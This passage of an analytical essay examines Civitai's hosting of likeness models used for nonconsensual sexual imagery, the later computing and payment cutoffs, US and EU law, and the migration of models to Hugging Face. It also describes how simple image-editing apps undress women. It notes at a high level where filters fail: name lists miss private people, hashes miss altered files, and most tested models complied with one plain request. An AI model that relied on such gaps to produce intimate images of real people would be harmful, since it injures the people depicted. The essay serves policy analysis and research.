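Maier's parable was a defence of allowing sexual content in general, and he gave no comparable reason for hosting models of people who had not agreed. A file that teaches a base model one actress's face does not improve how it draws other people's fingers. Civitai's database also marked likeness models with a "person of interest" flag, so the company could single out thousands of them without affecting other models.

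### Consent in harder cases

A model of oneself seems the easiest case, and Maier mentioned that early users had trained models on their own faces. Someone who uses such a model to make sexual pictures of herself has wronged nobody. Publishing the model is different, because strangers can then make pictures she never imagined, and her consent to the model doesn't cover each of those. A host could reasonably accept the upload after checking her identity, but it should tell her what others could do with the model and later remove it on her request alone. Maier also made models of his family members, but a maker can't consent for someone else, even a close relative.

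Parody is a harder case, because a total ban on likeness models would probably prevent some satire. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among those Civitai had deleted, and people might well use them to mock him. Hosts with broad powers do sometimes remove satire. Hugging Face took down a model that made Xi Jinping appear to sing, citing a licence that forbade political use of some of the underlying software. It is uncertain how much satire a ban would prevent. Wei and colleagues counted only 841 images of politicians from likeness models, and many base models can already draw a very famous face, but people parody actors and singers too. A narrower rule could allow models of heads of state and refuse models of private people. It couldn't guarantee how anyone used the permitted models, and a sexual picture of a politician is still nonconsensual intimate imagery if its maker calls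 it a joke.

404 Media also found concept models trained on performers who never agreed to it. If nobody in the finished picture is identifiable, the picture isn't nonconsensual intimate imagery, and a ban on likeness models doesn't cover the model that made it. But generative models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training material, so a model trained on only a few people might reproduce the likeness of one of them.

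In December 2023 Civitai began letting artists report that a model used their images. The company would then ask the model's maker about removing it. Maier said this had happened "maybe five or six times". An artist may recognise an imitation of her style, but a performer would find it much harder to tell that someone had used her photographs to train a model on a pose, unless the model's maker named the source.

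## What changed afterwards in computing, payments, law and hosting

The August 2023 article had little visible effect on Civitai at first. Over the next few months, the company launched its own image generator, introduced bounties and announced a new investor. The bigger changes came later, when Civitai's computing and card payment providers stopped serving it. Later stories in 404 Media's series clearly prompted some of these changes, but others had separate causes, and it is hard to trace any of the changes to the August article alone.

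### An investor and a computing supplier

In November 2023, 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* reported that the venture capital firm had led a $5.1 million seed round for Civitai. Andreessen Horowitz had not announced the deal, but its website listed five jobs at Civitai, all posted more than 30 days earlier, which suggests that the firm was already involved by October. When 404 Media asked about the investment, a Civitai employee said an announcement was coming shortly, and the company published one minutes later. 404 Media's questions may have hurried the announcement, but they did not lead to the investment. It isn't clear whether the firm committed its money before or after the August article.

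The next story had much larger consequences. In August, 404 Media had pointed out that computing power was one of the few limits on how many images people could make. By December OctoML was supplying that power to Civitai's new generator, and on 5 December 404 Media published an investigation based on OctoML's internal messages. According to 404 Media's podcast about the story, *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, the messages showed that the system had produced images that "could be categorized as child pornography". This was a judgement made inside OctoML, not a legal finding, but the company had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) reported that staff were particularly worried about one model, the third most downloaded on Civitai. 404 Media also saw prompts from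 users who had tried to make such images, and others asking for sexual images of real people.

Civitai responded the same day. It began refusing prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also introduced an embedding, a small add-on that steers what a model draws, to keep children out of sexual images. The generator applied it automatically whenever a prompt contained a mature theme or keyword. Civitai promised that the embedding would push the model away from drawing children as far as the technology allowed, but not that it would always work.

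By that evening the generator had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images, and a user's comment suggests the embedding had been in use since the night before. Maier claimed that month that the generator was producing about 3 million images a day, so perhaps half of all requests contained a keyword that triggered the embedding. These keywords are a loose measure of sexual content, but users seem to have asked for it often.

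OctoML at first indicated it would keep working with Civitai under tighter controls, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. It then put its own filter on every image it produced for the site. On 9 December it said it was ending the relationship, citing its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI".

404 Media tested OctoML's and Civitai's filters. OctoML's blocked even a plain request for a nude adult, and a Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block safe pictures too. Civitai's filter blocked requests that named two very famous singers, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. This kind of filter only blocks names on its list, which is unlikely to include private people.

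This is the clearest case of the reporting changing what a company did, though the December story caused the change, not the August one. The effect may have been brief. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML, and by Saturday morning it had announced a "new potential inference partner" (another company to run the models) and said sexual images might return the next day.

Criticism also came from researchers that month. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION, an index of 5.8 billion online images used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) that Civitai lacked safety measures against making images of children. This was too sweeping for Civitai's generator, where the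 embedding had been in place for two weeks. But Thiel also wanted reputable sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, which the embedding did not address. His criticism grew out of a study of training data, and nothing in the article connects it to 404 Media's work.

### Card payments and the likeness ban

Payment companies proved harder to replace than OctoML. Stripe kept serving Civitai after 404 Media exposed the arrangement in 2023, and serious pressure over payments became visible only in April 2025. 404 Media reported that Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content that month because payment processors insisted on it. Civitai also stopped letting people earn money from content showing real people and made such content harder to find.

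These measures did not satisfy the processors for long. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai announced on Monday 19 May that it would "pause" card payments from that Friday. Users would no longer be able to buy Buzz or start new memberships. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) introduced the likeness ban three days after that announcement.

The ban covered images as well as models, and applied to celebrities, influencers and private people, even in pictures suitable for all ages. It also covered fictional characters identified with an actor. Civitai gave the example of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. The notice included no exception for satire or for people who had uploaded models of themselves. Uploaders kept access to their material for "a short period of time" before Civitai removed it.

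Civitai's main stated reason for the change was that it was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." The company said it had to finish the change that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act in the United States and the European Union's AI Act. But the American law had been signed only days earlier, and the rule went well beyond both laws, neither of which would have required Civitai to delete an ordinary portrait of Harrison Ford. The payment companies' demands better explain the ban's timing, and probably its breadth.

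404 Media said its own reporting had added to the pressure. That is plausible, since it had been documenting how people used the site for almost two years by then, and a payment company looking into Civitai would have found those stories easily. However, 404 Media has an interest in the claim, and Civitai's notice does not mention the reporting or explain why the payment companies objected. The August article may have contributed, but it was probably not enough by itself, since the ban came 21 months later.

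Civitai added the ban to its terms of service and content guidelines, stating, "Real-person likeness content is no longer permitted on Civitai." It said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow some likeness models to return.

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, which had run competitions for model makers in 2023, announced that it too was restricting pornographic material and depictions of real celebrities. It called the change temporary and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The payment companies' demands went well beyond nonconsensual intimate imagery, since the restrictions also covered pornography that depicted no real people.

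Stability AI, which made the base models, also rewrote its acceptable use policy that month to forbid sexually explicit content, effective 31 July. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its generator on 30 July. It had looked for a way to avoid this until the deadline. The notice does not link the decision to 404 Media, and the decision affected images of invented people as much as images of real people.

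### What the American and European laws cover

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, the day Civitai announced the loss of its card payments. Rosenfeld and Myers (2025) explain in *2025 Take It Down Act Seeks To Rein in Both Real* that the Act targets the publication of intimate images without consent, whether authentic or computer-generated. It also requires services that host users' material to remove such images. According to Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, covered platforms have needed a process since 19 May 2026 for receiving notices and removing images within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, which took effect a year after Civitai cited the Act.

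On that description, the law covers images but not models. A likeness model contains no picture of anyone, so hosting one isn't the same as publishing an intimate image. The law could cover a sexual sample picture of the person displayed on the model's page, or the output of a hosted generator if somebody publishes it. Traverse Legal warns companies that make or store such images not to assume they are safe because they consider themselves neutral infrastructure.

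A victim can demand the removal of a picture once she knows about it, but the Act gives her no obvious way to demand the removal of the model that made it, and anyone with a copy of the model can make another picture in seconds. Because the Act deals with publication, it also does little about images that people make at home and never share.

European law has begun to target the tools as well as the sharing of images. An EU directive adopted in May 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter sexually explicit material of a person without consent and then make it available to the public, so it too applies only when an image reaches other people. The newer ban on "nudification" apps, which starts on 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems designed to create nonconsensual intimate imagery and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it, according to *Unmoderated by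 Design*, a report by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European watchdog AI Forensics. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban covers AI "systems", and under the AI Act a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A website that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system. So is a general image generator like Mage Space, which would at least need reasonable safeguards. It is much less certain how the ban applies to a LoRA that someone downloads and loads into their own software. It could cover the person who assembles the system but not the host that supplied the LoRA. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that critics consider the wording too narrow to cover every kind of harm.

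The European Parliament gave this ban final approval only on 16 June 2026, so Civitai can't have had it in mind in May 2025. The deepfake provisions already in the AI Act dealt mainly with labelling.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai's users had begun organising to save likeness models earlier in May 2025, when the company first indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. The grace period for uploaders gave them more time. By July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, under names so generic that their pages didn't identify the people depicted. The archivists kept a separate index identifying each file, and some used software to copy models to Hugging Face in batches.

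Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, so the 5,000 copies 404 Media counted were at most about a tenth of the total. There may have been more copies, since 404 Media could count only those it could match, and hundreds of people were still looking for others. Even so, the ban seems to have made most of these models harder to get, at least for a while.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies itself. Civitai identified every file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. 404 Media found the copies using a list of deleted models and their hashes from Wagner and Cetinic. Companies already use hashes to recognise known images of child abuse, and in December 2023 Rebecca Portnoff of the child protection organisation Thorn had told O'Brien and Hadero that companies should do the same for misused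 models. Changing a file even slightly gives it a new hash, but the method would have caught unaltered copies.

Hugging Face acted slowly and incompletely. When Transformer sent it the addresses of the models discussed in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed only some of them, and it did not ban the prolific uploaders Transformer had named. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that some of the models copied from Civitai stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests, and treats them as a breach of Hugging Face's policy on nonconsensual sexual content. That reading goes a little far, since the policy had no explicit rule against likeness models, though the company could have added one, as Civitai did.

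Other models went to less moderated places. *Monet* reports that harmful models suddenly moved to one such site immediately after Civitai's April 2025 rule change, a month before the likeness ban. The timing suggests that model makers chose to move, but archivists copying files in bulk could have produced the same pattern. Some makers tried to prevent copying by filling their models' descriptions with sensitive keywords, so that another site's moderation system would penalise anybody who re-uploaded them.

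*It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a short rise in the sharing of models and related tools on an anonymous forum in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's removals may have pushed people there. The link is fairly weak because the rise came two months after the removals.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined explicit models that people shared on the same forum. Nearly all of them were available through a single archive, and almost all the models there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of these at least once, yet people could still download them. The researchers started from models that people were still passing around, so the figure is not an estimate of how many deleted models survive overall. It does show that deletion often came too late, and the study recommends that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

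The original hosts had apparently never deleted the other 37%. This doesn't prove that Civitai failed to enforce its ban, because the figure combines two hosts and includes concept models, which the ban doesn't cover. Ghosh and colleagues could still see old bounties for real people on Civitai in 2026, which is better evidence of patchy enforcement.

### Apps that need only one photograph

In 2023, making a sexual image of a particular woman generally required a likeness model trained on a collection of her pictures. Newer image-editing models can work from a single photograph. Hugging Face offers them through Spaces, small apps that people use in a web browser and that run on the company's own servers. The company therefore generates images as well as hosting models, and it can't argue that misuse of these apps happens after a download, out of its reach.

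AI Forensics examined these apps in the summer of 2026. In one test, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, using one simple instruction and no tricks. Seven of nine did so. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, described this roughly correctly as seven of nine "top image tools". The summary of Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*, wrongly gave the result as "the majority of its models". Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models, and most have nothing to do with editing pictures. The researchers tested the models directly rather than through the apps, so a safeguard in an app's own code could still have blocked the picture.

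In a separate test, the researchers used a language model to look for such safeguards in the source code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. They found that only 3% had any check on their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Together, the two tests make it likely that most of the leading image-editing apps would have complied, although the researchers did not test this directly.

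For a third test, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the site and recorded what people asked for. The apps always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. In 83% of the sexual requests, or about 61% of all requests, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. Of the people pictured, 95% were women. Roughly 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

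Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the apps as sexual. That is doubtful, since a user who met an error message might have reworded the same request several times, and they deliberately recorded nothing about who sent each one. The figure counts requests rather than people and covers one week on a few apps, but it is still far too high to attribute to an occasional bad actor.

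Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas celebrities dominated the likeness models on Civitai. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated. If many were real, this is the shift Hany Farid described in 2023. A ban on likeness models does not prevent it, because the user supplies the face in a photograph.

AI Forensics did this work as the EU prepared its ban, and its report doesn't build on 404 Media's investigation. The report quickly reached the US Congress. On 30 July 2026, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked how the company reviewed Spaces, how many it had removed and how victims could report them, and requested answers by 20 August.

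According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Requiring a filter in the most popular image-editing apps is a much smaller task than applying a single filter to 1.5 million apps, which might well be impractical. A few Spaces already used a free checker that came with Stable Diffusion. Hassan also asked which duties fell to Hugging Face, to the person who runs a Space and to the developer of the underlying model. That division of duties may determine who is breaking the law under the European ban.
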